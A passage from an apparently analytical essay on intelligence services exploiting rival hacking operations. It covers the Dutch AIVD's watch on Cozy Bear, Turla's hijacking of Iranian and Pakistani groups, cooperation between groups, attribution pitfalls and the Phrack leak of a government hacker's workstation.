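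In the NSA's terms, the AIVD was doing active collection, but it also used a camera, which appears in none of the four modes on the NSA's slides. The NSA itself received third-party intelligence, because the Netherlands is one of its Third Parties and chose to share the results.

### The State Department, November 2014

Within months the Dutch saw Cozy Bear prepare an attack on the US State Department. The Russians had collected email addresses and the login details of several civil servants, and used these to enter the unclassified part of the department's network. The AIVD and its military counterpart, the MIVD, told the NSA's liaison officer at the American embassy in The Hague, who alerted US agencies. This was the first Dutch warning to the United States about the group, according to DutchNews' *Dutch security service hackers monitored Russian interference in US* (2018), an English summary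 of the investigation.

Defenders from the NSA and the FBI then cut the link between the malware inside the department and its command-and-control server. The Russians set up a new server, the defenders cut that link too, and this went on for 24 hours.

Defenders normally learn of an attacker's new server when one of their own computers contacts it, and by then the attacker may already be stealing files. The Dutch were watching from the attackers' side, so they could tell the Americans where the servers were. The NSA opened a direct line to Zoetermeer to get the information faster.

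It is less clear than de Volkskrant suggested how much the defence depended on the Dutch. Richard Ledgett, then the NSA's deputy director, described the fight at an Aspen Institute event in March 2017 without naming the attacker or the department. "So we were able to see them teeing up new things to do," he said. He credited the NSA's own intelligence-gathering side and did not mention an ally. Both accounts could be true if, for instance, the NSA used server addresses from the Dutch to break in and watch for itself.

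Ledgett also got the date wrong, placing the fight in late 2015. An NSA spokesman confirmed in Nextgov's *NSA Engaged in Massive Battle with Russian Hackers in 2014* (2017) that it happened in 2014, but declined to discuss the other details. Some later retellings move it to 2016, which wrongly makes it part of that year's election hacking.

The defenders eventually drove the Russians out. The department shut down its unclassified email for a weekend and said the reason was maintenance. A former official called that explanation a "cover story" to keep the Russians from expecting their removal.

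By then the Russians had used the department to reach the White House. Somebody there received an email that appeared to come from the State Department, clicked on a link and entered login details on the page that opened. The Russians got into servers that held President Obama's sent and received emails, but not those that handled messages from his personal BlackBerry. They read correspondence with embassies, diaries, and notes on policy and legislation. The Dutch warned the Americans about this break-in too. Hackett (2015) had reported the link between the two intrusions in *U.S. officials say Russians hacked White House computer system*, almost three years before the Dutch story, citing officials who spoke to CNN.

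The Dutch watch made the defence faster but did not prevent the theft. The Russians may have been inside the State Department's network for some time before the Dutch warning. In Defense One's *Once Stealthy, Russian Hackers Now Go Toe to Toe with US Defenders* (2017), Kevin Mandia, the head of the security company FireEye, recalled responding to a breach of an American government agency in about August 2014. He linked the hackers to the Russian government and said, "They knew we were observing them, but didn't go away." Mandia would not name the agency, but if it was the State Department, the Dutch warning came about three months into the intrusion.

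### Warning an ally without losing the source

Guerrero-Saade and Raiu doubted that a service with this kind of access would often risk it by warning the victims. The NSA kept collecting the documents that Chinese hackers stole from the United Nations. The AIVD, however, warned the victim and kept its access. According to de Volkskrant, it was still watching Cozy Bear when the group attacked the Democratic Party in the summer of 2015.

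The Russians' boldness may have protected the Dutch. Hackers who know that defenders can see them inside a victim's network can easily explain the loss of their servers, and have no particular reason to suspect that someone is watching their own corridor. A quiet intrusion that ended abruptly would have raised more suspicion.

The AIVD also had more reason to warn the victim than an agency that only spies would. It combines intelligence, security and signals intelligence in one service, which its annual report described as unique in the world (AIVD, 2026). The same director is therefore responsible for collecting from Cozy Bear and for protecting the Dutch ministries that the group attacks. In this case the victim was also an ally that could offer a great deal in return.

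### The claims about the 2016 election

The Dutch story attracted attention mainly because of what it said about the American election, and that part has held up less well.

According to de Volkskrant, the AIVD saw Russian hackers take thousands of emails and documents from the Democratic Party, and so witnessed Russia's interference in the election. But two Russian groups broke into the party's network separately, and the leaks came from Fancy Bear, not Cozy Bear. Fancy Bear belongs to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. In July 2018, six months after the Dutch story, American prosecutors charged twelve GRU officers over the hacking and leaking. Lawfare, a website on national security law, also attributes the selective leaks to the GRU, including the leak of emails from Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta.

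What the Dutch saw in 2015 was therefore ordinary spying, and a camera outside an SVR team's room would not have shown them the GRU. Reporters confused the two groups from the start. The Moscow Times' *Dutch Spies Exposed Russian Hackers in U.S. Election Meddling* reported that the United States suspected Cozy Bear of leaking the emails.

The journalists' sources also said that the Dutch access was the reason three American agencies had "high confidence" that the Kremlin was behind the attack on the party. The access must have helped the agencies attribute the SVR's part in the attack. But security companies that examined the party's computers had identified both groups from their malware, so the attribution did not depend on the Dutch access. It is also hard to see how access to Cozy Bear could have made anyone confident about the GRU's part.

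The article's third claim was that the Dutch evidence gave the FBI grounds to open its investigation into Russian interference, but that evidence was not the official reason for investigating the Trump campaign. According to *How Barr's Quest to Find Flaws in the Russia Inquiry Unraveled* (Savage, Goldman and Benner, 2023), Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, found in a December 2019 report that the inquiry was based on a tip from an Australian diplomat that a Trump campaign adviser had seemed to know in advance that Russia would release hacked Democratic emails. John Durham, the prosecutor whom the attorney general assigned to look for wrongdoing in the inquiry's origins, thought the tip justified only a preliminary investigation, but in almost four years he presented nothing to contradict Horowitz's facts. The six sources may have been thinking of the FBI's work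 on the hacking itself, to which the Dutch evidence was plainly relevant.

### American documents that came back from Moscow

The AIVD evidently copied more than the hackers' plans. Savage and colleagues reported that a Dutch spy agency had infiltrated its Russian counterpart's servers and given the CIA a trove that included memos by Russian intelligence analysts. Documents that the US government declassified in July 2025 show what such a trove contains. emptywheel's *How John Durham and Chuck Grassley Covered Up Getting Ass-Handed by Russia* sorts the material into the SVR's own discussions and the raw files they discuss, which the SVR had stolen from American think tanks, the State Department and the president's executive office, among others.

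An annex to an inspector general's report on the FBI describes thumb drives with similar contents, which the bureau received from a source called T1. According to a passage quoted by Empower Oversight (2025), an American group that supports whistleblowers, the drives held data that hackers had taken from the president's executive office, the State Department, the House of Representatives and other victims. The published text does not identify T1, but the Dutch are the obvious candidate. If T1 was Dutch, a Dutch service had copied American government correspondence from the Russians and chose to share it with the FBI.

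The Americans made limited use of the drives, which officials considered too sensitive to review fully because they might contain the victims' privileged data, according to the Washington Examiner's *FBI ignored key evidence in Clinton email investigation, DOJ watchdog reveals*. A draft FBI memo recommended analysing them to assess the damage to national security, but the bureau decided against it. The drives had been in an FBI office in Northern Virginia since 2018 when two committee chairmen asked the bureau's director in July 2025 to have them reviewed, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Crawford, Grassley Call on Director Patel to Review Untapped Information* (2025).

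The Russian memos caused much more trouble than the stolen files. Some, purportedly based on the emails of Leonard Benardo, an executive at the Open Society Foundations, described a supposed plan by Hillary Clinton to tie Donald Trump to Russia's hacking. Before an American analyst read such a claim, somebody had described a conversation in an email, the SVR had stolen the email, translated it and written a report about it, the Dutch had copied the report, and the Americans had translated it back. Tricia Anderson, an FBI lawyer, listed ways the claims could have been distorted, including exaggeration by the original speakers, embellishment by the Russian authors and mistakes in translation.

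Durham investigated the memos for years because they suited his theory that the Clinton campaign had conspired against Trump. Benardo denied having met or written to the congresswoman one memo said he had been in touch with. Durham's eventual "best assessment" was that the supposed Benardo emails were "a composite of several emails" that Russian hackers had stolen from think tanks. One passage was identical to an email by someone else, at the Carnegie Endowment.

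Some American analysts suspected that Russia had planted disinformation in the memos, which would mean that the SVR knew or feared that someone was reading its files. A simpler explanation is that SVR officers padded their reports to please their superiors. The CIA seems to have believed in 2017 that the report and at least some of the emails were not fabrications. A service that copies a rival's analysis also copies the rival's mistakes, and neither the Dutch nor the Americans could look at the SVR's server again to check the memos.

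The memos may also help to date the Dutch access. De Volkskrant reported that it lasted between one and two and a half years, which means it ended between the summer of 2015 and the beginning of 2017. The CIA had one of the memos by 28 July 2016. If the AIVD took that memo through the same break-in, the access lasted at least two years. But nobody has confirmed that the memo came from that break-in, and the AIVD may have had another way into the SVR.

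### What the Dutch got, and what it cost them

The Americans thanked the Dutch with cake and flowers. In 2016 the heads of the two Dutch services, Rob Bertholee of the AIVD and Pieter Bindt of the MIVD, discussed the access with James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, and Michael Rogers, the head of the NSA. In return the Netherlands received knowledge, technology and intelligence. One source thought it "highly likely" that this included the results of a late 2015 operation in which the NSA hacked the mobile devices of several senior Russian intelligence officers. The NSA learned from these devices that the Russians searched the internet for news of an attack shortly before carrying it out. It is unknown whether the Dutch also received anything on the downing of flight MH17, which killed many of their citizens.

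The details come from anonymous sources, but the exchange is plausible. The AIVD writes in its report for 2025 that it pays attention to the quid pro quo in all its partnerships. A small country with one exceptional source can trade what it learns for a share of what a much larger agency collects, which gives it a reason to pass on more than a bare warning.

After sharing their intelligence with the Americans, the Dutch no longer controlled who knew about the source. American intelligence officials told journalists about the "western ally" and its cameras because, according to de Volkskrant, they wanted to prove the Russian interference that Trump refused to acknowledge. People in Zoetermeer and The Hague were angry, and some felt betrayed. The heads of both Dutch services complained and felt that the Americans did not understand them. Both services became much more cautious about sharing.

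The leak probably did not end the Dutch access, which even on the longest estimate was over by about January 2017, some three months before the Post's story. A columnist in The Moscow Times (2018) assumed that Cozy Bear had discovered the spies, and argued that there was no longer any reason to keep the evidence secret. De Volkskrant offered a more ordinary explanation, that hacking groups often change their methods and a new firewall can be enough to shut out an intruder. There is no public evidence that the Russians noticed anything before the newspapers reported it. The leak still did harm, because it gave the SVR reason to check the cameras in its other buildings and to consider which of its officers the Dutch could now recognise.

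The next disclosure concerned the memos. Weeks before the 2020 presidential election, John Ratcliffe, Trump's director of national intelligence, told a senator in a letter what "Russian intelligence analysis" had claimed about Clinton. He acknowledged that officials did not know whether the claim was accurate. He also declassified nearly 1,000 pages of intelligence material for Durham's use, over the objections of the CIA director, Gina Haspel. Savage and colleagues reported that the letter infuriated Dutch intelligence officials because the Dutch had provided the memos in the strictest confidence.

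In July 2025 the second Trump administration went further and released Durham's annex itself, which the Justice Department (2025) presented as a step towards accountability for the "Russia collusion hoax". The administration blacked out much of the detail about where the documents had come from, but the press had been naming the Netherlands for years. A Dutch member of parliament asked whether the house could see what the AIVD had shared. The interior minister neither confirmed nor denied anything, and replied that the government informs parliament about specific intelligence through its committee on the intelligence services (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2025).

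Server addresses like those the Dutch passed on in 2014 stop being useful within hours, and the Americans could use them without explaining where they came from. The memos stayed politically useful for nine years, and every official who wanted to use them in public had to reveal something about the source. Passing on a warning is therefore much less risky for a service in the AIVD's position than handing over a rival's files, though the files may bring more in return.

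### Dutch sharing with the United States in 2025 and 2026

In the spring of 2025 the Dutch services were still sharing data with the Americans. Bertholee and Bindt, who had discussed the Cozy Bear access with Washington in 2016, told Nieuwsuur that the relationship should be reconsidered. Bertholee wanted to exchange data only under strict conditions, and Bindt called a re-evaluation a "no-brainer", DutchNews reported.

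That October their successors, Erik Akerboom of the AIVD and Peter Reesink of the MIVD, told de Volkskrant that they were sharing less information with the United States and more with European services, according to DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025). "That we sometimes don't tell things anymore, that is true," Reesink said. Akerboom said the services now decided case by case what to share and were alert to the politicisation of intelligence and to human rights violations. He would not say what they were holding back. Neither man could rule out that raw data about Dutch citizens still reached the Americans.

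The two directors described this as the first time that events in the United States had directly shaped Dutch intelligence ties. If the earlier reporting is right, the services had already grown wary after the leak and Trump's first election, so the change was mostly that their directors now said so openly. Neither mentioned Cozy Bear or the memos in the published quotations. But the administration had just released an ally's intelligence for use in a domestic quarrel, which gave them an obvious example of politicisation.

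Some of the exchange has moved to Europe. Akerboom described a leading group of northern services, from the Netherlands, Britain, Germany, the Scandinavian countries, France and Poland, that now share more with each other, including raw data. In its annual report of April 2026, the AIVD called the growth in European cooperation a turning point and said it had more than doubled its contributions to the European Union's joint intelligence analysis in 2025. It also listed the criteria Dutch law requires it to apply to every partner service, which include how well the service is embedded in a democracy, its respect for human rights, its reliability and its data protection.

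The break is only partial. When the MIVD published its own report that month, Reesink told journalists that the Netherlands still had a strong relationship with the United States, but that Europe "needs to stand on its own two feet", according to Deutsch (2026). Nobody has said whether the Dutch would still call the NSA's liaison officer if they saw Russian hackers entering an American department today. They probably would, since a warning requires little of them and protects an ally that has much to give in return. Deciding whether to share a trove of the SVR's own files would be harder than it was in 2016.

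## Hijacked operations observed by security researchers

The AIVD could watch Cozy Bear because it was inside the group's network, and the public learned of this only because officials talked. Security companies have no such access, but they run protective software on many computers. Some also carry internet traffic, and occasionally one obtains a copy of a spy group's server. In these ways they have repeatedly found one group's tools on machines that another group controlled.

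Most of the well-documented cases involve Turla, a Russian group that some companies call Secret Blizzard or Waterbug. Kaspersky also found its malware on the Magnet of Threats. The US government attributes Turla to Center 16 of the FSB, which intercepts communications and breaks into foreign networks. The Slovak security company ESET counts the 2008 breach of the US Defense Department among Turla's operations. This was probably the breach behind the NSA's first signature. According to Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024), Turla had used the tools or servers of at least six other groups in the previous seven years, which suggests a deliberate method.

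### What outsiders can see

A security company whose software runs on a victim's computer can see which files arrived and, if the software was already running, in what order. From this it can often identify two hacking groups on one machine, and occasionally catch one group's malware installing the other's. The company cannot see what happened on the attackers' own servers.

Lumen, an American telecommunications company, operates an international internet backbone, so its research team, Black Lotus Labs, can tell which addresses exchanged data, when, and roughly how much. The team came across Turla by accident. In *Sheep Dipped*, a conference talk, Adamitis traced the discovery to a routine investigation of an attack on a power generation company. The victim's server led the team to a network of machines that a Pakistani group was using. Because the team kept watching those machines, it noticed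 when someone else began to connect to them.

Researchers can learn more from access to an attacker's server than from either of these. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu describe two finds of this kind from their work at Kaspersky. In March 2014 the company was examining a hacked website from which a group known as Crouching Yeti controlled its implants. Someone had briefly altered the group's control panel so that it loaded an invisible one-pixel image from an address in China. Whoever controlled that address could have recorded details of each operator who opened the panel, such as where they were connecting from. The machine in China appeared to be another hacked server, and the researchers took its use as a crude attempt to mislead anyone who noticed the change.

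The other find was on a server that a group called NetTraveler used to store its scripts and disguise its route to its victims. Kaspersky obtained a copy of the whole disk, which contained a small backdoor that the group had no reason to install, since its operators could already log in normally. The backdoor waited for a connection and ran whatever code arrived without requiring a password, so anyone who discovered it could have used it.

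Neither find reveals who was responsible or what they took. The image in the control panel could only have helped identify Crouching Yeti's operators, and a police force or security company might want that as much as a rival service would. The NetTraveler backdoor is better evidence of attempted theft because it gave full control of the server, but its lack of a password suggests somebody much less careful than the NSA. A rival that copied NetTraveler's traffic from a cable would have left nothing on the server's disk.

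### Turla on Iranian servers

*Waterbug*, published by the American security company Symantec on 20 June 2019, was the first public account of Turla working through Iranian servers. An Iranian group that Symantec calls Crambus, and others call OilRig or APT34, had been in the network of a Middle Eastern organisation since at least November 2017. The first trace of Turla, on one of the organisation's computers, dates from 11 January 2018. The next day that computer downloaded a password-stealing program from a server that Crambus was known to control.

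Symantec concluded that the program was Turla's. It was a free hacking tool cut down to a single function and wrapped in a custom packer, a layer of code that hides a program from antivirus software. Symantec had seen this packer only on malware that it attributed to Turla. The program had appeared once before, in a 2017 attack on a British educational organisation, where one of Turla's tools had delivered it.

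Symantec considered four explanations. Crambus might have written the program, but then Turla's arrival a day earlier would have been an odd coincidence. Turla might have planned from the start to make the attack look Iranian, but then it had no reason to attack two other computers on the network with its own tools on the same day. Turla might have noticed the Iranians while preparing its attack and used their server to confuse investigators. Or it might have needed the Iranians' access to get into the network. Symantec could not see how Turla first entered, so it did not settle on a motive. It thought a hostile takeover much more likely than an arrangement between the groups, partly because leaked Iranian documents had shown that Crambus's control panel was easy to break into.

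On 21 October 2019 the NSA (2019) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, gave a much fuller account in a joint advisory. Turla had acquired two Iranian implants, Neuron and Nautilus, together with the data it needed to operate them. It first tried them on victims it already controlled through its own malware, Snake, and then used them to attack new victims. The victims of the two implants, many of them in the Middle East, included military establishments, government departments, scientific organisations and universities.

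Turla also looked for computers that the Iranians had already compromised. It scanned addresses in at least 35 countries from the networks of its Snake victims, searching for an Iranian web shell, a small program on a web server that carries out an intruder's commands. A scanning log that investigators recovered from one victim listed more than 3,500 addresses. Turla used the web shells it found to enter networks and install other tools. It needed the Iranians' cryptographic keys to send commands to the shells, so it must have taken the keys beforehand. In some other cases, someone using an address associated with Iranian hackers installed an implant, and one of Turla's servers later connected to it.

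Turla also put its own implants on the machines from which the Iranians ran their operations. It copied files, a record of the operators' keystrokes, lists of their current victims, the passwords to their servers, and the code for building its own versions of Neuron. Turla therefore used active acquisition, victim stealing and repurposing, three of the four modes on the NSA's slides, against one service.

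The advisory describes the Iranians as "almost certainly not aware of, or complicit with" what Turla did. The scanning supports this, because a partner would have given Turla a list of the Iranians' victims, but Turla had to search thousands of addresses to find them.

The two agencies did not explain how they knew what Turla had taken. A victim's computer would not list the files taken from the Iranians' own machines, so somebody must have examined one of those machines, seized a server that Turla used or recorded the traffic between them. If the NSA or GCHQ was already watching either group, the advisory relies partly on the agencies' own fourth-party collection. They might equally have received the data from a hosting company or a partner government.

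### Turla and the Pakistani operators

On 4 December 2024, Microsoft and Lumen reported that Turla had taken over servers belonging to a Pakistani espionage group, in an operation that had lasted two years. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0156, and others call it SideCopy or Transparent Tribe. It spies mainly on Afghanistan and India. Turla got into 33 of the group's command-and-control servers. Microsoft dates Turla's activity to November 2022 and Lumen dates it to December, a difference that may only reflect what each company could see. Lumen recorded contact with one of the servers as late as 21 November 2024.

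Lumen was already following the Pakistani group, so it noticed that eleven of the group's servers were exchanging data with the same three rented machines. The machines came from a hosting company that the group had not used before. Lumen could not tell from traffic records alone who was renting them, but Microsoft recognised them as Turla's.

Neither company knows how Turla got into the servers. The Pakistanis had been using some of them for a long time before Turla arrived. On others, Turla was installing its tools just as the Pakistanis began to use them, possibly because it was already reading the operators' files and learned about new servers immediately. Turla installed a backdoor on the servers, along with a program that records anything copied to the clipboard. Hackers who manage servers by hand often copy and paste passwords, so the program was probably a good way to collect them.

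In Afghanistan, Turla used the Pakistani implants to install its own malware on computers belonging to the foreign ministry, Afghan consulates abroad and the General Directorate of Intelligence, the country's intelligence agency. Lumen's records suggest Turla was selective. Three Afghan addresses contacted its servers for only a week, while three others did so for months and sent large amounts of data.

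By April 2023 Turla had moved from the servers to the Pakistani operators' computers. Lumen's best evidence is that on 4 May an IP address in Pakistan was logged in to one of the group's known servers for four and a half hours, and for more than two hours that day was also connected to a server from which Turla controlled its implants in Afghanistan. Turla was therefore probably spying on one of the group's operators while they worked. Lumen believes Turla could have used this access to take the group's tools, passwords to its servers and its victims' networks, and files from earlier operations. By mid-2024 Turla was using two of the group's implants, which Lumen thinks it took from the operators' computers.

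Lumen suspects that hackers' own computers are especially easy to break into. Hackers cannot safely run modern security software, because it may send their unknown tools to its maker, as Kaspersky's program did with the NSA developer's files. They also routinely delete their logs, which destroys evidence of anyone who has broken in.

Turla acted differently towards India. It had access to a number of servers that controlled CrimsonRAT, an implant the Pakistanis had used against the Indian government and military, but Lumen saw it contact only seven of them. Lumen never saw Turla install its own malware in an Indian network, and Microsoft saw it do so once. Turla mostly put its tools on the servers where the Pakistanis stored files stolen from Indian military and defence institutions. Microsoft suggested that the reason might be political, that different parts of the FSB might be responsible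 for the two countries, or that Microsoft had missed some of the activity. The political explanation is plausible, since Russia has long had good relations with India. Copying Indian files from a Pakistani server would leave no Russian implant in Indian networks for investigators to find.

Microsoft pointed out that this method also has disadvantages. Turla got access to the computers that Pakistan wanted to spy on, which were not necessarily the ones Russia would have chosen. The Pakistani tools could also set off an alarm that led investigators to Turla's own tools. The same danger made NSA operators pull back from machines where they found unfamiliar hackers.

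The published cases account for all six of the groups in Microsoft's count. Besides the Iranians and the Pakistanis, Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Exploit Rival Attackers' Infrastructure for Espionage* lists two from 2022. Turla tried to use a backdoor belonging to Tomiris, a group in Kazakhstan, and it used Andromeda, an old piece of criminal malware. The criminals had let some of Andromeda's web addresses expire, and Turla registered them again, so computers still infected with Andromeda reported to Turla. In the remaining two cases, both in Ukraine, Turla reached its targets through Amadey, a criminal botnet, and through another group's backdoor.

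Turla used the Amadey botnet to get onto many computers, then chose which ones to examine further. Microsoft found that the chosen computers included some that connected through Starlink, the satellite internet service common on the Ukrainian front line. Microsoft also saw a sign that Turla might not have controlled the botnet's servers. If it did not, it may have paid the criminals for access rather than stealing it.

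### Groups that share access willingly

In September 2025 ESET reported that Turla was working with another Russian group, Gamaredon. Gamaredon attacks many Ukrainian institutions, and ESET estimates that it has compromised hundreds if not thousands of machines. ESET had found Turla on only seven machines in Ukraine in 18 months, and four of those had both groups' malware in February 2025.

Records from one of the four machines show that on 27 February a Gamaredon tool downloaded a second Gamaredon tool. Seventeen seconds later, the second tool fetched an instruction to start Kazuar, a Turla implant that had been on the computer for about two weeks. ESET thinks that Kazuar may have stopped working when the victim installed ESET's software, and that Turla used Gamaredon's access to restart it. In April and June, Gamaredon's tools installed Kazuar directly on machines.

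ESET thought it very likely that Gamaredon had given Turla access. It thought it unlikely that Gamaredon was using Kazuar itself, because it doubted that such a noisy group would have limited so valuable a tool to a few machines. It also thought it unlikely that Turla had hijacked Gamaredon, but could not rule this out because one of Gamaredon's tools contained a key that anyone could use to change the web page that gave the tool its orders. For a hijacking, Turla would also have had to reproduce the rest of Gamaredon's chain of tools.

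The traces on these machines look much like those Turla left in Afghanistan, where it also used another group's implants to install its own malware on a few chosen computers. Cooperation is more likely in Ukraine because both groups belong to the FSB, Turla to Center 16 and Gamaredon to Center 18, which does counterintelligence. The centers' KGB predecessors worked together to monitor foreign embassies, and Ukraine's security service had reported a joint campaign by the two centers in 2018. Gamaredon had also given access to another group, InvisiMole, by 2020. ESET's conclusion that Turla and Gamaredon cooperated is probably right, but it depends heavily on knowing whom the two groups work for.

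Chinese groups also seem to share access. In October 2025, Trend Micro's *The Rise of Collaborative Tactics Among China-aligned Cyber Espionage Campaigns* described how a group called Earth Estries installed the malware of another group, Earth Naga, at a retail company in the Asia-Pacific region in November 2024 and at a government agency in Southeast Asia in March 2025. An earlier attempt in late 2023 failed because Trend Micro's software blocked Earth Naga's tools.

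At the government agency, Earth Estries probably broke into an internal web server in January 2025 and moved on to other machines in March. From 18 March it tried several ways to install ShadowPad, a backdoor that several Chinese groups use. These included using one of its own implants and stolen passwords. Because ShadowPad alone could not identify Earth Naga, Trend Micro relied on the server this copy reported to, which it linked to servers Earth Naga had used before.

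Trend Micro calls the arrangement "Premier Pass", after theme park tickets that let visitors skip the queue, and thinks such a service may be emerging among Chinese groups. Earth Naga would not have to break in or search the network. Trend Micro says it has seen few cases and infers that only a small circle has access. In August 2026 Lumen's *The infrastructure quartermaster* used the phrase "China-nexus state enablement model", which suggests that Lumen, too, now sees central support behind some Chinese groups.

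### Telling theft, cooperation and coincidence apart

Trend Micro cautions that finding two groups' malware together does not prove they are cooperating, because either may have got in without the other's knowledge. It proposed three conditions that together make cooperation the more plausible explanation: there is no sign that one group hijacked the other, the second group's malware arrived through the same process or network session as the first group's, and that malware or its servers belong to a different group.

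These conditions are reliable only if researchers can see enough of the operation. An investigator who examined only the Afghan computers would have seen a Pakistani implant download Turla's malware, but no trace of the hijacking, which took place on servers elsewhere. All three conditions would have been met, and the investigator might have concluded that Russia and Pakistan were working together. Trend Micro's Chinese case has the same weakness, since its evidence comes mainly from the victims' networks. But Earth Estries used several separate routes to install ShadowPad, and a hijacker would have needed control of all of them.

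The best evidence that a group stole another's tools or access, rather than being given them, comes from the original group's own machines. Turla had implants on the Iranians' equipment and the Pakistani operators' computers, which a partner would not normally need. Gaps in the second group's knowledge can also point to theft. Turla knew how to control the Iranian web shells but not where they were, as would be expected if it had stolen only part of the Iranians' information. When researchers have neither kind of evidence, they have to consider whether the two groups work for the same government, which can only make one explanation more likely than the other.

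When two groups share only a victim or something that anyone can use, coincidence is the most likely explanation. Trend Micro found Earth Estries and Earth Naga at the same telecommunications companies in April and July 2025, but counted these as separate break-ins. It also treats groups that enter through the same vulnerable public server as, at most, loosely coordinated. Several attackers can easily find the same weak server.

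Guerrero-Saade and Raiu may have read too much into one such overlap. In 2016, Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, used an obscure service for naming internet addresses. The only other spying group known to have used it was DarkHotel, in 2014. Because the two groups were long-standing adversaries, the researchers concluded that Lazarus had probably copied DarkHotel's choice. That is possible, but anyone could sign up for the service, and two groups using it two years apart is weak evidence of copying.

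### Who gets the blame

Researchers can misidentify groups that use each other's tools and servers. In 2016 DarkHotel and a group Kaspersky calls ScarCruft used the same hacked website for attacks, and Kaspersky and other researchers at first concluded that the two were a single group. DarkHotel's links were in use by April, in a campaign Kaspersky named Operation Daybreak, and ScarCruft's Operation Erebus began on 26 May. ScarCruft may have noticed DarkHotel's attacks and broken into the same site.

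The researchers distinguished DarkHotel from ScarCruft by their victims and methods. DarkHotel emailed selected targets, mostly Chinese, and used a zero-day exploit. ScarCruft put its exploit on websites and concentrated on South Korea. The confusion remains in one passage of Guerrero-Saade and Raiu's paper, which attributes Operation Daybreak to ScarCruft. Later passages attribute it to DarkHotel, which is consistent with their correction.

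Neuron was misattributed for longer. The NCSC published advisories about Turla's use of Neuron and Nautilus in late 2017 and early 2018, and as late as June 2019 Symantec described Neuron as Turla's custom tool. Four months later the NCSC and the NSA announced that both implants were very likely Iranian. By then, public reports had credited Turla with the tools for almost two years. The usual worry about stolen tools is the reverse, that the original owner will be blamed for the thief's attacks.

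The correction also weakened part of Symantec's argument about the Middle Eastern victim. Symantec had concluded that the packer was exclusive to Turla partly because Turla had used it on the program that installed Neuron. If Neuron was Iranian, the packer might have been Iranian too, although Turla could have repackaged the tool after stealing it. The conclusion that Turla had hijacked an Iranian operation still held because the NSA and the NCSC had independent evidence, including direct connections from Turla's servers to the Iranian control panels.

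The Pakistani case carried the more familiar risk of false blame. Turla loaded its malware with the same legitimate program the Pakistanis used and gave its files similar names. Microsoft thought this might be an attempt to pass as the Pakistanis. An Afghan investigator who discovered the Pakistani implant could easily have blamed Pakistan for the Russian files too. Lumen thinks Turla works this way partly to shift blame, and expects the practice to continue as Western governments expose more Russian operations.

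Turla took most of the Indian files it wanted from Pakistani servers. Anyone who investigated the Indian victims would therefore have found a Pakistani operation and correctly blamed Pakistan, but wrongly assumed that only Pakistan had the files. Lumen advises organisations to treat every break-in as equally serious, even if it looks like ordinary crime, because Turla has also used criminals' access.

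Even so, researchers can still attribute some of these operations. They identified Turla in the Iranian and Pakistani cases because it also used servers and malware that they recognised as its own. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu distinguish between grouping similar attacks, which companies can do well, and naming the organisation behind them, which they think usually requires the wider sources of a government agency. Stolen tools make both harder, but an attacker can be recognised if it also uses even a few of its own tools or servers.

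### The workstation published in Phrack

In August 2025, two hackers who may have acted without an intelligence service released the contents of a government hacker's computer through the hacker magazine Phrack (Saber and cyb0rg, *APT Down*, 2025). Around 10 June, they had copied the virtual machine he used for development and a server he rented for phishing, or tricking people into giving up their passwords. Phrack handed out printed copies at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas on 8 August, according to Intel 471's *The Phrack Leak* (2025). Saber and cyb0rg call the man "KIM" and believe he belongs to Kimsuky, a North Korean spying group.

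The 8.9-gigabyte dump contains backdoors with source code and operating instructions, about 20,000 entries from his browsing history, and the logs of a phishing attack on South Korea's Defense Counterintelligence Command that had been running days earlier. It also contains material he had stolen, including the source code of the South Korean foreign ministry's email system, passwords to a mobile operator's internal servers, and thousands of files of certificates and keys that officials use to sign documents. He had written a program to crack the passwords protecting these files. He also had access to Onnara, the system South Korean ministries use for documents and communication with each other, according to The Diplomat's *China Hacked South Korea's Government, But Was It Really North Korea?* (2025).

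Saber and cyb0rg did not reveal how they got in, but the dump suggests it may not have been very hard. One of their target's passwords was a simple pattern of neighbouring keys. His virtual machine had access to the main disk of the computer it ran on, so an intruder in it could read the computer's files. The administration page of his phishing tool had a password, but anyone who knew a fixed value in the tool's code could bypass it. This fits Guerrero-Saade and Raiu's low opinion of how hackers protect their own machines.

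Who he worked for is still in dispute. As evidence that he worked for North Korea, the two hackers cited his Korean system settings, his use of web addresses already linked to Kimsuky, his South Korean targets, and his habit of working from nine to five Pyongyang time. But he also translated Korean into Chinese, took the Chinese Dragon Boat holiday off, and was interested in Taiwan's government and military. A note to the user of one of his exploits read, in translation, "contact us if the exploit fails". The same exploit installed a backdoor that the security company Mandiant attributes to a group it suspects is Chinese. Saber and cyb0rg cautiously concluded that he was Chinese and served both countries.

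They also asked whether he was deliberately imitating Kimsuky. One of his web addresses had once pointed to a server linked to the group, but it pointed somewhere else during the month of a phishing attack recorded in his logs. *Larva-25010*, a study by the South Korean security company AhnLab, reports a high possibility that he is Chinese and does not speak Korean. DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* describes a hybrid between North Korean attribution and Chinese resources. The language evidence seems the strongest, because a North Korean would have no need to translate Korean into Chinese, whereas working hours and web addresses are easy to fake. But it is weaker evidence of who employed him. The researchers could not establish that from a copy of his computer, whereas the Dutch had identified their hackers' employer using a corridor camera.

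The identity of the leakers is uncertain too. A commentator on the national security site War on the Rocks argued that the passages about Chinese holidays and language read like intelligence conclusions and that the packaging of the leak may be deceptive. The public evidence does not rule out that a state service was behind the two pseudonyms, in which case this was ordinary active collection that somebody decided to publish. Still, other researchers have analysed the files, and nothing in them obviously required a state's resources. The leak is good evidence, though not proof, that a couple of skilled individuals can do to a government hacker what Turla did to the Pakistanis.

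The two hackers also behaved differently from a service that wants to keep its access. Phrack warned the Defense Counterintelligence Command on 16 June, and the Unification Ministry, the mobile operator and South Korea's computer security agencies in July, so that they could change their passwords before publication. It received only anonymous replies. In August, Saber and cyb0rg released everything, including the stolen source code and the officials' certificates, so anyone could download South Korean files that one hacking operation had held in June.

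## Stolen hacking tools reused by another state

Turla took the Iranians' and Pakistanis' tools from the computers they worked on. A state can also get a rival's tool without breaking into the rival's network, for instance by recording an attack on its own computers or buying a copy. Two Chinese groups used code from the Equation Group, presumably the NSA, before the Shadow Brokers put that code online in April 2017. After the leak anyone could download the tools, so only earlier use shows that a group got them some other way.

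### Buckeye and the DoublePulsar backdoor

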